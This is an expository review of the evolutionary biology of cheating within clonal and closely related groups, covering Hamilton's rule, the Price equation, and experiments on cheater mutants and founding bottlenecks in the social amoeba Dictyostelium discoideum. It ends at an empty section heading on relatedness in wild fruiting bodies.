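# Cheating, conflict and policing within clonal and highly related groups

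## Relatedness, cheating and why a clone can still contain conflict

In evolutionary biology, cheating means taking more than one's share of the benefits a group produces, or contributing less than one's share, at the expense of the other members. It is easy to explain among unrelated individuals but more puzzling among close kin, and most of all among genetically identical cells, which pass on the same genes whichever of them reproduces. Yet it happens there too. The cells of an animal's body all descend from one fertilized egg, but some form tumours. One lineage of Cape honeybee workers in South Africa copies itself without mating and takes over other bees' colonies. In the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a slime mould, starving cells gather into a fruiting body. Some die forming a stalk that lifts the others off the ground as spores, and some strains leave their partners to form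 most of the stalk.

A clone is a set of cells or organisms that descend from one ancestor without sex and are genetically identical except for new mutations. These mutations cause most of the conflict within clones.

*The evolution of cheating in viruses* (Leeks, West and Ghoul, 2021) defines cooperation as a trait that raises another individual's lifetime reproductive success and that evolved at least partly for that reason. The second condition excludes by-products, so a tree that happens to shade a seedling is not cooperating with it. Many bacteria cooperate in this sense by releasing siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron. Any cell nearby can take up the iron, whether or not it made the molecules. Altruism is cooperation that leaves the actor with fewer offspring of its own. A bacterium is therefore an altruist if making siderophores loses it more offspring than the iron it takes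 up gains it. A neighbour that takes up the iron without making siderophores is a cheater.

### Hamilton's rule

A gene that lowers its bearer's reproduction can still spread if the help reaches other carriers of the same gene. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a condition, which biologists now write as

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the actor and b the benefit to the recipient, both counted in offspring. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely than chance the two are to share the gene in question: 1 for clone-mates, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for cousins and 0 for random members of the population. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, used an equivalent form, in which the gain to others per unit of loss must exceed 1/r, which is two for a full sibling and eight for a cousin. By the same logic, selection favours taking from a relative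 only if the taker can use at least a fraction r of what the relative loses. The taker can therefore waste up to half of what it takes from a full sibling, or seven-eighths of what it takes from a cousin, before selection opposes the theft.

At r = 1, the rule reduces to b > c. Selection then favours any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper, and favours theft only when the thief gains more than the victim loses. Gaining one offspring at the expense of one of the victim's is neutral between clone-mates, but selection always favours it when the victim is less related. Hamilton (1964) concluded in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* that a clone should show the highest degree of mutual altruism, and no competition except where competition serves the whole.

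The same result holds when a whole group shares the benefit. dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018), in *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, model a patch of N cells in which each producer pays c and all N members split a benefit b equally. The producer recovers b/N, so its net cost is c − b/N, while its neighbours together receive (N − 1)b/N. Production spreads when

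r × (N − 1)b/N > c − b/N

In a group of ten cells, suppose each producer gives up c = 1 to make a benefit b = 5 that all ten share equally. A producer gets back only half of what it gives up, so production dies out if the cells are unrelated. Production spreads once relatedness, r, exceeds about 0.11. At r = 1, the condition is again b > c, regardless of group size.

Most familiar plants and animals grow from a single cell. In *Group Maintenance in Aggregative Multicellularity*, Jahan, Larsen and colleagues therefore put relatedness among the cells of such an organism at 1 and conclude that the cells have little to gain from conflict.

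### Relatedness at a single gene

Hamilton saw that his prediction fits bodies much better than free-living asexual microbes, which compete about as hard as sexual species do and show little sign of altruism. He suspected that some supposedly asexual populations occasionally have sex, and so are not really clones. He also pointed out that mutation reduces relatedness. If each division carries a chance m of mutation at a given gene, two cells each n generations from their common ancestor still match there with probability (1 − m)²ⁿ. If m is 1 in 100,000, clone-mates take tens of thousands of generations to become as distantly related as full siblings, which is more than a year of unbroken growth for a bacterium that divides every 20 minutes.

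His remaining point works much faster. At the gene that has just changed, Hamilton wrote, "to the new mutant all individuals have zero relationship".

The r in Hamilton's rule is relatedness at the gene that causes the behaviour, not across the whole genome. If one bacterium in a clone of a million acquires a mutation that shuts down siderophore production, it still matches its neighbours at every other gene. But none of the neighbours carries the mutation, so harming them does not reduce the number of its copies, and the mutant can use the resources it saves to make more. Relatedness can therefore be indistinguishable from 1 across the genome but roughly 0 at the gene that causes the cheating.

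Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007), in *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, give the measure for a single gene. If a cheating variant has frequency p in the whole population and frequency p_y in a cheater's own group, then

r = (p_y − p) / (1 − p)

While the variant is rare in the population, p is close to zero and r is the cheaters' share of the group. The mutant among a million bacteria therefore starts with r at one in a million. r rises as its descendants outgrow their neighbours, and reaches 0.5 when they make up half the group. If one of them founds a new group alone, every member of that group carries the mutation, so r is 1 and the cheaters have no cooperators left to exploit.

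So the early stages favour cheating. Hamilton conceded that his model does not apply to brand-new mutations, and that this exception helps selfish genes and slightly hinders altruistic ones, though he expected an altruistic mutation to overcome so slight a barrier before it had recurred many times. He thought that a selfish mutation in a clonal population gains an immediate advantage, and that the damage it does later slows its spread without stopping it. This is plausible for a single well-mixed population, but where organisms live in separate groups, the damage can limit cheating more because it falls on the groups that contain the cheaters. Even a cheater that eventually loses may spread locally for a while, and dos Santos and colleagues call the harm that such outbreaks do to cooperators "cheat load".

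### Selection within groups and selection between them

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates these two effects. Applied to cheaters in groups, it reads in words:

*change in the overall share of cheaters = (covariance between a group's share of cheaters and its relative output of offspring) + (average change in that share inside groups, with productive groups counting for more)*

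The covariance is negative when groups with many cheaters leave fewer offspring. *The Price Equation Program* interprets the first term as selection between groups and the second as selection within them.

In a simple example, two groups have 100 cells each, with 10 cheaters in the first and 90 in the second, so cheaters make up half of all the cells. Cheating lowers the fitness, here the average number of offspring, of everyone in the group. A cooperator's fitness is 1 minus 0.8 times the share of cheaters in its group. A cheater's fitness is 1.2 times that of a cooperator in the same group because the cheater skips the work.

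| | Group with 10 cheaters | Group with 90 cheaters | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring per cooperator | 0.92 | 0.28 | |
| Offspring per cheater | 1.104 | 0.336 | |
| Offspring of all cooperators | 82.8 | 2.8 | 85.6 |
| Offspring of all cheaters | 11.04 | 30.24 | 41.28 |
| Cheater share before | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Cheater share after | 11.8% | 91.5% | 32.5% |

The cheaters' share rises within both groups but falls overall, because the first group leaves nearly three times as many offspring as the second and most of those offspring are cooperators. In the equation, selection between groups lowers the cheaters' share by about 19.2 percentage points, and selection within groups raises it by 1.7.

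If the same 200 cells are rearranged so that each group is half cheaters, the groups have equal output, the first term is zero, and cheaters rise from 50% to 54.5% in both. The cheaters are no better at cheating than before, so the difference comes from how the cells are grouped. Under the single-gene formula, r falls from 0.64 in the first arrangement, where a cheater's group is on average 82% cheaters, to 0 in the second.

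But looking at only one generation overstates the cooperators' success. Inside each group the ratio of cheaters to cooperators grows by a fifth every generation, and if the groups stayed sealed, cheaters would be a majority even in the first group by the thirteenth generation. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps the groups different from one another. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* describes the same requirement for partners with equal access to a cooperator's benefits. With the payoffs above, a rare cheater spreads only while its r is below about 0.21, because 1.2 × (1 − 0.8r) then exceeds 1, the fitness of cooperators in groups without cheaters. Its r is far below that threshold when it is a new mutant inside a large clone, and far above it in a group founded by a single mutant.

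Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, argues that the equation's value lies in defining selection, in reply to some theorists who dismiss it as true but empty. He grants that it predicts nothing by itself. This matters here because the 0.8 and the 1.2 are invented, and the corresponding figures for real groups have to come from experiments.

Gardner also explains that kin selection and group selection are two ways of splitting the same total change. The rb − c of Hamilton's rule equals (b − c)r, for selection between groups, minus c(1 − r), for selection within them. *Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* uses the same kind of split for a different problem. A perfect clone has no internal conflict in the sense that the within-group term is zero when r = 1. A cheating mutation lowers r at one gene, which makes that term nonzero again.

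### What counts as cheating

Leeks and colleagues use a definition of cheating that Ghoul, Griffin and West proposed in 2014. First, the trait must raise the cheat's inclusive fitness (an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on relatives, weighted by r) and lower the cooperator's. Second, both effects must arise because the cheat benefits from cooperation that evolved to benefit other cooperators. A strain that leaves more offspring than its neighbours only because it divides faster is therefore not cheating.

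When a suspected cheat lacks the cooperative trait altogether, a growth experiment can test whether it meets the definition. The cooperator must grow better than the cheat when each is alone, worse than the cheat when they are together, and worse in the mixture than it did alone. Leeks and colleagues cite a defective poliovirus that meets all three conditions and uses shell proteins that intact viruses make. Some biologists prefer a narrower definition that includes only cheats that evolved from cooperators, which excludes the cuckoo. The choice of definition hardly matters within a clone, because every cheater there has cooperating ancestors.

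The evidence often meets neither standard. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), a review of partnerships between species such as figs and fig wasps, found many reports of poor partners but very little fitness data to show that any of them were cheaters.

The usual names for the kinds of cheater come from research on slime moulds. Medina, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater success*, distinguish three kinds by how they behave alone and in a chimera, a body built by more than one genetic lineage. An obligate cheater cannot make a fruiting body on its own and tends to become spores when it has partners. A facultative cheater takes more than its share of the spores in a chimera but builds normal fruiting bodies among its own kind. A fixed cheater puts the same proportion of its cells into spores whether alone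 or with partners, and gains an advantage when its partner puts in a smaller proportion. Fixed cheating is the closest of the three to a mere difference in success, and *Migration in the social stage of Dictyostelium discoideum amoebae impacts competition* notes that it can be predicted from how each strain behaves alone.

Medina and colleagues think that only obligate cheaters threaten cooperation itself. If facultative cheaters took over a population, they would be surrounded by their own kind and would go back to cooperating. The cheaters in the worked example are closer to obligate cheaters, because a group of 100 of them would leave 24 offspring, compared with 100 from a group of cooperators.

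Conflict within a clone depends on how often cheaters arise and what stops them from spreading. How often they arise depends on the mutation rate and the number of cells that can mutate. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, an account of slime-mould experiments there, explains that when groups grow from single cells, most cheaters meet only other cheaters. The exceptions are new mutants among cooperators, which become a problem if mutation is frequent enough and the group large enough. The green alga *Volvox* runs little risk, since by Hamilton's count a colony of some 10,000 cells takes only 14 rounds of division. The risk is greater in a human body, which has trillions of cells and replaces many of them for decades. Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, argues that every large cooperative system needs overlapping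 layers of safeguards to stop cheaters from spreading, even when its members are genetically identical.

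## How cheating strains of slime mould get more than their share of spores

Cells of *Dictyostelium discoideum* that have lived apart gather to build a fruiting body, whereas a *Volvox* colony or a human body grows from one cell. The fruiting body can therefore contain several lineages, and if one strain avoids forming the stalk, others may form it instead.

### From starvation to fruiting body

For most of its life *D. discoideum* is a single-celled amoeba that crawls through soil and leaf litter, eats bacteria and divides in two. When the bacteria run out, tens to hundreds of thousands of starving amoebae gather, some from hundreds of micrometres away, and form a slug. The slug crawls up to a centimetre or two towards light, which brings it to the soil surface. Cells at the front of the slug are on course to become stalk (prestalk cells), and most of those behind them to become spores (prespore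 cells). At the surface the slug turns into a fruiting body. About 20% of its cells die building the stalk. The rest become spores, which the stalk holds up to a few millimetres above the ground.

*Cooperation and conflict in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (Medina, Shreenidhi and colleagues, 2019) describes what the survivors gain. A slug can cross gaps in the soil that a lone amoeba cannot. Spores survive cold, drought and digestion by animals, and the stalk holds them where passing animals can carry them away. When experimenters knocked fruiting bodies over, fruit flies dispersed fewer spores. An amoeba cannot get these benefits alone, because the species makes hardy spores only in fruiting bodies.

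In a chimera, the cells that die building the stalk also lift another strain's spores. Suppose two unrelated strains supply equal numbers of cells, and one withdraws a hundred of its cells from the stalk. It gains up to a hundred spores, while the weaker stalk harms both strains equally. Each strain therefore does best if the other builds the stalk.

Recognition genes keep some strains apart, but many mix. *Altruism and social cheating in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* (2000) reported that clones from one field population readily formed chimeras, and that half of the mixtures had a clear cheater and victim. Wells (2000), in *This amoeba is a cheater*, noted that the more effective cheaters had an advantage only in mixtures and made no extra spores when they developed alone.

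### How experimenters measure cheating

To test for cheating, an experimenter grows two strains separately, mixes their amoebae in known proportions, usually half and half, and lets them starve and develop. One strain carries a gene for a fluorescent protein. The experimenter then kills every cell that is not a spore with detergent and counts the glowing and dark spores to find each strain's share. Most slime-mould researchers would say that a strain has cheated if it supplied half of the cells but ended up with 60% of the spores.

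In *A new social gene in Dictyostelium discoideum, chtB*, Santorelli, Kuspa and colleagues (2013) applied this test to the mutant *chtB* and its parent strain. The mutant produced 59.9% of the spores. In control mixtures of labelled and unlabelled parent cells, the split was 50.1% to 49.9%, so the label did not cause the mutant's larger share.

Alone, about 83% of *chtB* cells became spores, compared with 72% of parent cells, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if it were real, and both strains kept to those proportions in the mixture, *chtB* would have formed only about 54% of the spores. It formed significantly more, so it is a facultative cheater, meaning that it behaves differently when mixed with another strain, and not merely a fixed one.

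A facultative cheater can gain by putting fewer of its own cells into the stalk (self-promotion) or by making its partner put in more (coercion). The 2019 review by Medina and colleagues illustrates the difference with two strains, A and B, that each turn 80% of their cells into spores when alone. With 100 cells of each, the results are as follows.

| | Spores from A | Spores from B | A's share of spores | Stalk cells |
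|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cheats | 80 | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| A promotes itself | 90 | 80 | 52.9% | 30 |
| A coerces B | 80 | 70 | 53.3% | 50 |

Self-promotion and coercion produce almost the same spore shares, so researchers cannot distinguish them with the standard test. They can distinguish them by measuring the stalk, which self-promotion shrinks but coercion does not.

### Three mutants

The first cheater that researchers studied closely was *chtA*, also called *fbxA*. *Dictyostelium amoebae lacking an F-box protein form spores rather than stalk* (2000) traced its behaviour to the loss of a type of protein that usually helps mark other proteins for destruction. In a mixture, *chtA* cells become spores, while normal cells that have already switched on spore genes end up in the prestalk region. This is coercion, but *chtA* is severely handicapped because it cannot make spores without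 a partner.

Cheaters do not always have such a handicap. In 2008 Santorelli and several of the same colleagues published a search for cheaters among 10,000 mutants, each with a piece of foreign DNA inserted into its genome. They grew the mutants together for 20 rounds of feeding, fruiting and germination, so that any mutant with more than its share of spores became more common each round. According to WashU's *Cheating — and getting away with it*, the screen selected only mutants that could also build fruiting bodies alone. It pointed to more than 100 genes, with widely varying functions, whose loss leads to facultative cheating. Because damage to any one of these genes can cause cheating, new cheaters are more likely to arise within a clone than if cheating required a rare and precise change.

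As of 2023, researchers had characterized only two of those genes, *chtB* and *chtC*, according to *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*.

The *chtB* mutant became 26 times more common over the 20 rounds. To see how it cheats, Santorelli and colleagues gave parent cells a marker that stains them blue when a prespore gene is active. Fewer parent cells stained in mixtures with *chtB* than in mixtures with other parent cells, so the mutant stops some of its partner's cells from becoming spores. A second marker, for a prestalk gene, showed no increase in prestalk cells, but the cells that did not become spores may have joined kinds of prestalk cell that the count missed.

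The *chtB* mutation had no detectable disadvantage in the laboratory. The mutant's fruiting bodies looked normal, its spores germinated about as well as the parent's, and in liquid its cells doubled every 7.6 hours, compared with 10.3 hours for the parent. The mutant's absence from the wild is therefore hard to explain. High relatedness can stop a cheater that does badly among its own kind, but the *chtB* mutant does at least as well alone as its parent. Santorelli and colleagues infer that the intact gene must have some benefit in nature, because otherwise mutations would have destroyed it long ago. They suggest that the mutant may have shorter stalks, but they did not measure them.

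In *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum*, Khare and Shaulsky (2010) worked out more of how the *chtC* mutant cheats. The intact gene helps keep prestalk cells developing into stalk, and without it some of them become spores instead. Khare and Shaulsky stained for a gene that becomes active early in prestalk cells and found that fewer than one in 10,000 spores of the normal strain had started out as prestalk cells, compared with 1 to 2% of *chtC* spores. A pure *chtC* clone still builds normal-looking fruiting bodies with the usual number of spores.

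When *chtC* mutants are mixed with normal cells, the normal cells take over places that the mutants leave empty at the front of the slug, and more of the normal cells become stalk. The mutants switch from prestalk to prespore no more often in a mixture than on their own, so their advantage comes from the normal cells' response. Slugs of very different sizes keep nearly the same ratio of prestalk to prespore cells, which suggests that cells can sense a shortage of one type and correct it. The mutants appear to exploit this regulation.

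If so, *chtC* should fail against a partner that does not fill the gap. Khare and Shaulsky tested this with two other mutants, *tagA* and *tagB*, which both stay out of the front of the slug when they develop with normal cells. *tagB* moved forward when its partner was *chtC*, made more prestalk cells and lost spores. *tagA* did not move forward, and *chtC* could not cheat it. But leaving a gap is not enough to make a strain a cheater, because *tagA* also leaves the front of the slug to normal cells and takes only about half of the spores.

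### An obligate cheater that shortens the stalk

In 2024, Medina and colleagues measured how much stalk a mixture loses to a cheater, which none of these experiments did. They used EC2, an obligate cheater that had evolved in the laboratory at low relatedness from a wild strain, NC28.1. They mixed EC2 with its ancestor so that EC2 made up 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100% of the cells, and repeated the experiment on three separate days. They picked three fruiting bodies at random from each plate and measured the stalks under a microscope.

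Stalks were 0.134 mm shorter for each additional 10% of cheaters. The fitted line falls from 1.6 mm for the ancestor alone to about 0.9 mm for an equal mixture. The cheaters' frequency accounts for 47% of the variation in height. Some aggregates with many cheaters built no stalk and counted as zero. Without them the decline was still 0.122 mm per 10%, so these failures did not create the trend. Differences in the number of cells did not create it either.

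Medina and colleagues used the pattern to work out how EC2 cheats. A normal clone of 100 cells would put 20 into the stalk. If EC2 forced its partner to make up the whole shortfall, a mixture of 100 cells would still produce a full-height stalk until cheaters exceeded 80%, when fewer than 20 normal cells would remain. If EC2 merely kept its own cells out of the stalk, which is called self-promotion, the normal cells would still contribute a fifth of their number. The stalk would then contain 10 cells in an equal mixture and 6 when cheaters make up 70%. They found that stalks became shorter across the whole range, which fits self-promotion better.

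This is good evidence against full coercion but weaker evidence against partial coercion, because stalks would also shrink if the partner made up only some of the shortfall. The analysis also fitted only a straight line, which would slope downwards even if stalks stayed at full height up to a frequency of 80% and then collapsed. The argument therefore rests on the heights at lower frequencies, not on the slope. The result may not apply to every obligate cheater, since *chtA* coerces its partners.

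A self-promoting cheater harms its own spores along with its partner's, because they all sit on the same short stalk. Medina and colleagues propose this as a second limit on obligate cheaters, besides their failure when alone. EC2 evolved without this limit because experimenters moved the spores by hand. The limit's severity in soil is uncertain, because the fruit-fly experiment compared standing fruiting bodies with flattened ones and did not measure how much a 40% shorter stalk reduces dispersal. Still, researchers have screened thousands of wild isolates without finding an obligate cheater.

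### Resistance and manipulative cheating

Selection favours a mutation that protects a strain from coercion. Khare and Shaulsky describe earlier experiments that selected for resistance in populations containing *chtC*. The experiments produced mutants that *chtC* could not cheat, some of which also suppressed its cheating of other strains. Such resistance may help explain why *chtC* mutants have not taken over in nature. Genes involved in cheating and resistance have also evolved unusually fast, as we would expect if each new way of cheating favours a new defence.

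Most theory about cheating leaves this out, because it treats a cheat as an individual that simply cooperates less. Liu, West and Wild (2022), in *The evolution of manipulative cheating*, model individuals that can also change what others do. Each divides its effort among four uses: reproducing selfishly, manipulating others, suppressing manipulation by others, and helping the group. Manipulation transfers reproduction from the others to the manipulator. In words, the model is:

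*fitness = (own selfish effort + what it takes from others − what others take from it) ÷ (average selfish effort) × (group productivity)*

Group productivity is 1 minus the average effort that members put into selfishness, manipulation and suppression. Suppose ten individuals each spend 0.4 of their effort on selfish reproduction and the rest on helping the group. Productivity is 0.6, and so is everyone's fitness. One of them then moves 0.2 of its effort from helping to manipulation. In the simplest version of the model, with no suppression, this raises its share of the group's output by a fifth. Productivity falls only to 0.58, so the manipulator's fitness rises to about 0.70 while that of the others falls to 0.57. But if all ten carry the same gene and all manipulate, their shares stay equal, and both productivity and everyone's fitness drop to 0.4.

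The same logic explains the model's main result, that selfishness, manipulation and suppression all settle at lower levels when relatedness is higher. Manipulating a clone-mate wastes effort, so there is little manipulation to suppress.

Selfishness and manipulation can rise and fall in cycles instead of settling when there are two forms of manipulation, each with its own form of suppression. In the simulations, these cycles occurred only when relatedness was below about 1/6, and recombination between the traits stopped them. Relatedness in wild *D. discoideum* fruiting bodies averages above 0.8, so these cycles are unlikely to explain the species' variety of cheaters.

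An arms race can also occur at higher relatedness. In another simulation, with relatedness at 1/3, new forms of manipulation appeared one after another, and each spread until a matching form of suppression made it useless. But Liu and colleagues added each suppressor to the simulation 400 generations after the manipulation it blocked, so the simulation illustrates how an arms race would proceed but does not show how often mutation would supply the right defence.

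### Whether unequal shares are cheating

A strain can produce the most spores in a mixture without owing its long-term success to cheating. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) grew 24 populations of the same eight wild strains for ten life cycles. They started each cycle in half of the populations with 500 spores per plate, so that most amoebae fruited with their own strain and relatedness was 0.82. In the other half they used 50,000 spores per plate, which mixed the strains and lowered relatedness to 0.31. The same strain came to dominate all twelve high-relatedness populations. In all twelve low-relatedness populations, that strain and two others prevailed.

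In mixtures with the five losing strains, each of the three winners took slightly less than its share of spores, though the difference was not significant. This suggests that the winners did not succeed by cheating the losers. Two of the winners did exploit the third, but one of those two dominated at high relatedness, where it had the fewest partners to exploit.

The winners did better because they made more spores from the same starting number, or stopped feeding and began to aggregate sooner. Amoebae divided 13 to 20 times between one fruiting stage and the next, so a small advantage while feeding could outweigh a gain made once per cycle. Neither trait explains why one strain did so much better than the other two at high relatedness, and Saxer and colleagues suspect unknown interactions during feeding. They also could not entirely separate the effects of relatedness and density, because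 they used one to control the other. Their results do not contradict the evidence for cheating in particular mixtures, but they show that success in those mixtures is a poor guide to which strain will take over.

Total spore production is also ambiguous evidence that a strain has evolved to exploit strangers. If strains promote themselves, mixtures should produce more spores and less stalk than the same strains do alone. Mixtures do often produce extra spores, though studies disagree about whether their stalks are shorter. But Jahan, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the coordination hypothesis*, found more spores than expected even in mixtures with no history of conflict, which they made by combining lines with their own ancestors. The lines had gone through 30 transfers to fresh food without ever starving, so there had been no direct selection on how they behave in fruiting bodies.

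Spore counts also don't measure spore quality. A strain that makes more than its share of spores could still leave fewer descendants if those spores are poor, and it would then not meet the stricter definition of cheating, which requires a gain in fitness. The spores of *chtB* germinated about as well as its parent's (72% compared with 76%), but germination on a plate of food doesn't test how well spores disperse or survive long waits in the soil.

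Even among genetically identical cells, those that leave fewer spores can leave better ones. In *Effects of prey quality through the life cycle of the social amoeba*, Liang, Steele and colleagues (2026) fed different bacteria to amoebae of a single strain and a fluorescent version of it. Some ate *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an excellent food, while others ate *Pseudomonas vindicans*, either the wild form, which resists being eaten, or a mutant that amoebae eat easily. The researchers then washed the amoebae, mixed them in equal numbers and let them fruit. *Klebsiella*-fed cells left significantly fewer than half of the spores in mixtures with cells fed on either form of *Pseudomonas*. Yet their spores hatched faster, and so were better by that measure.

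Between two strains, such an unequal split would look like cheating. Here the two sides had the same genes apart from the label, so there was no cheating gene for selection to favour. The result also shows what might determine which cells in a clone die. Earlier work cited by Liang and colleagues found that cells become prestalk if they divide between 90 minutes before starvation begins and 40 minutes after it, and prespore if they divide at other times. Starvation begins at an arbitrary point in each cell's cycle, so clone-mates with the same diet are equally likely to become prestalk. If cells divide once every ten hours, at evenly spread times, just over a fifth will divide in that window, and twice as many will if they divide every five hours.

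Food can affect a cell's odds of becoming a spore by changing how fast cells divide. Amoebae fed *Klebsiella* multiplied faster than those fed the resistant *Pseudomonas*, so more of them should have been in the window when starvation began. Division rate cannot be the whole explanation, because amoebae fed the edible *Pseudomonas* multiplied about as fast as those fed *Klebsiella* and still left more spores. *Pseudomonas* may alter the amoebae chemically, or well-fed cells may respond later to starvation and lose the best positions.

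Poor food did not always increase a strain's share of the spores, either. Cells fed on the two forms of *Pseudomonas* shared the spores equally when they developed together. But after a dose of a drug that blocks protein production, those that had eaten the resistant form produced a median of only 27% of the spores. Experimenters can avoid such effects by feeding both strains the same bacteria, but strains in soil may eat different bacteria. Researchers have isolated nearly identical *Pseudomonas* bacteria, with and without the gene activity that makes them hard to eat, from a single wild fruiting body.

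## Why starting each group from one cell keeps cheaters rare

Unlike a slime-mould fruiting body, a body that grows from a single cell starts with no genetic variation, so any cheaters must arise by mutation as it grows. A bottleneck is a stage at which one or a few cells start a new group.

### How a single founder separates cheaters from cooperators

Suppose one cell founds a group, and a mutation during growth turns one of its descendants into a cheater that leaves more than its share of spores. Each spore then founds a new group alone. Most spores come from cooperators, so most new groups start without cheaters. The few groups founded by the cheater's spores contain only cheaters, and they fail if the cheater is obligate. The mutation therefore gives an advantage only in the group where it arose. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022) describe this effect in *Multicellularity in animals* as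 a shift from selection among cells to selection among groups.

Larger founding parties do this less well. If a share x of a group's cells are cheaters, the variance in cheating among those cells is x(1 − x). When N cells drawn at random found each new group, the average variance that remains inside the new groups is

(1 − 1/N) × x(1 − x)

When each group starts from a single founder, all the variance is between groups. With two founders per group, half of it is, and with ten, a tenth. With a million founders, all but a millionth of the variance stays within groups, where cheaters can keep gaining.

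Suppose that a cell has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming an obligate cheater at each division. Cells double 20 times before they fruit, so one founder produces about a million cells. Each cell's lineage has gone through 20 divisions, so on average 20 in a million are cheaters. A cooperator has an 80% chance of becoming a spore, but a cheater always becomes one. Fruiting therefore raises the ratio of cheaters to cooperators by a quarter, to about one to 40,000.

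If each spore founds its own group, one new group in 40,000 fails and the others start again without cheaters. The share of cheaters at the end of every round is the same. If a million mixed spores found each group instead, the cheaters carry over, mutation adds another 20 per million, and the ratio rises by a quarter again. After t rounds it is

cheaters ÷ cooperators = 0.0001 × (1.25ᵗ − 1)

| Rounds | Cheaters among spores, one founder per group | Cheaters among spores, a million mixed founders |
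|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025% | 0.0025% |
| 10 | 0.0025% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 0.0025% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 0.0025% | 7.5% |
| 40 | 0.0025% | 43% |
| 50 | 0.0025% | 88% |

Groups founded by a million cells produce fewer spores as cheaters spread, but all the groups are affected almost equally, so the loss does not favour cooperators.

The one-founder result depends on cheaters failing in groups made up only of cheaters. A facultative cheater would survive the bottleneck, but it would have no victims in the groups it founded, so its share would not grow faster and faster. Each round of mutation would still add another one in 40,000 spores, and after 40 rounds about 0.1% of spores would carry the mutation.

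### Slime moulds with a million founders

Kuzdzal-Fick, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient*, tested both halves of this argument on *D. discoideum*. They started 24 lines from one laboratory strain. In each round, about a million spores hatched, fed, divided and formed fruiting bodies. The researchers then mixed the new spores thoroughly and put a million of them on a fresh plate, so a new mutant was almost always surrounded by cells that lacked its mutation. The experiment ran for 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations.

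At the end, the researchers mixed each line with its ancestor in equal numbers. According to Strassmann and Queller, in *Challenges in multicellularity solvable with studies of social amoebae*, the descendants in 18 of the 24 lines cheated the ancestor to a statistically significant degree. (*Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, a later study of the same lines, puts the number at 19.) On average, 31% of the clones from a line could no longer form a fruiting body alone, and in the worst line 69% could not. The researchers tested a few of these non-fruiting clones against the ancestor, and three-quarters cheated. Mixtures with more non-fruiting clones produced fewer spores.

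The companion experiment measured how often mutation produces such cells. According to ScienceBlog's *Cheating cells are destined to fail*, the researchers put 90 lines through 70 bottlenecks each, every time picking one amoeba at random to start the next colony. They never let the amoebae form fruiting bodies, so selection could not remove a mutant that had lost the ability. After about 90,000 divisions in all, some lines cheated their ancestor, but every line could still fruit.

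Observing no losses in 90,000 divisions gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one division in 30,000 destroys the ability to fruit. At that rate, mutation alone would have made at most about 1% of cells non-fruiting over the 290 generations of the other experiment. The actual figure was 31%, which suggests strong selection for these mutants when founders are mixed, provided that the two sets of lines mutated at similar rates.

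The same bound can be used to estimate how large a clone could grow from one cell before cheaters became common. The researchers estimate that this would take 100 generations or more, according to Washington University in St. Louis. ScienceBlog reports their estimate that after 60 doublings, enough to make a colony with the mass of a blue whale, cheaters would be 0.003% of the cells. The 90,000 divisions alone can't establish a figure that low, because they are also consistent with about 0.2%, though even 0.2% would hardly affect the stalk.

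The evidence that a bottleneck is enough to keep cheaters rare is less direct than the evidence that mixing is harmful. The 90 lines show that non-fruiting mutants are rare, but the researchers calculated what would happen to these mutants in fruiting bodies rather than observing it. *D. discoideum* also copies its DNA very accurately. Its rate of single-letter changes may be a hundred times lower than that of baker's yeast, according to *The Rate and Effects of Spontaneous Mutation on Fitness Traits*. A whale-sized colony of cells that copied their DNA less accurately would contain more cheaters.

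### Repeated changes in one receptor gene

*Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* traced some of the cheating to its genetic causes. Sequencing the 24 lines that had evolved with a million founders revealed 38 single-letter changes in 29 genes. Ten of these were in one gene, *grlG*, which encodes a receptor on the cell surface, and no other gene had more than one. *grlG* also had four deletions and an inversion. Fourteen of the 24 lines had acquired a change in this gene, and every change affected the protein. This many independent changes in one gene are very unlikely to arise by chance, so losing or altering the receptor must have helped the amoebae in this experiment.

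To find out whether the changes stop amoebae from fruiting, the researchers examined 167 more clones. In lines with changes in the first half of the gene, which encodes the part of the receptor that binds its signal, 89% of non-fruiting clones carried the change, compared with 4% of fruiting clones. Changes in the second half were about equally common in fruiting and non-fruiting clones. These changes also spread, and the researchers suggest that they might cause cheating without preventing amoebae from fruiting on their own, but they have not tested this.

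Some earlier work suggested that the receptor detects folate, a chemical that leads amoebae to bacteria, so the mutants might have spread because they fed better, with the loss of fruiting as a side effect. To test this, the researchers looked at lines of three wild strains that had also gone through repeated mixing, but with a transfer every 48 hours, before the amoebae could fruit. Among some 2,000 clones, they found none that had lost fruiting entirely, and an average of 3.1% with misshapen fruiting bodies. If non-fruiting mutants had an advantage during feeding, they should have spread in these lines too, so their success probably came from the social stage. The comparison is imperfect because the 24 lines came from a laboratory strain and these came from wild ones.

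### How related are cells in wild fruiting bodies?

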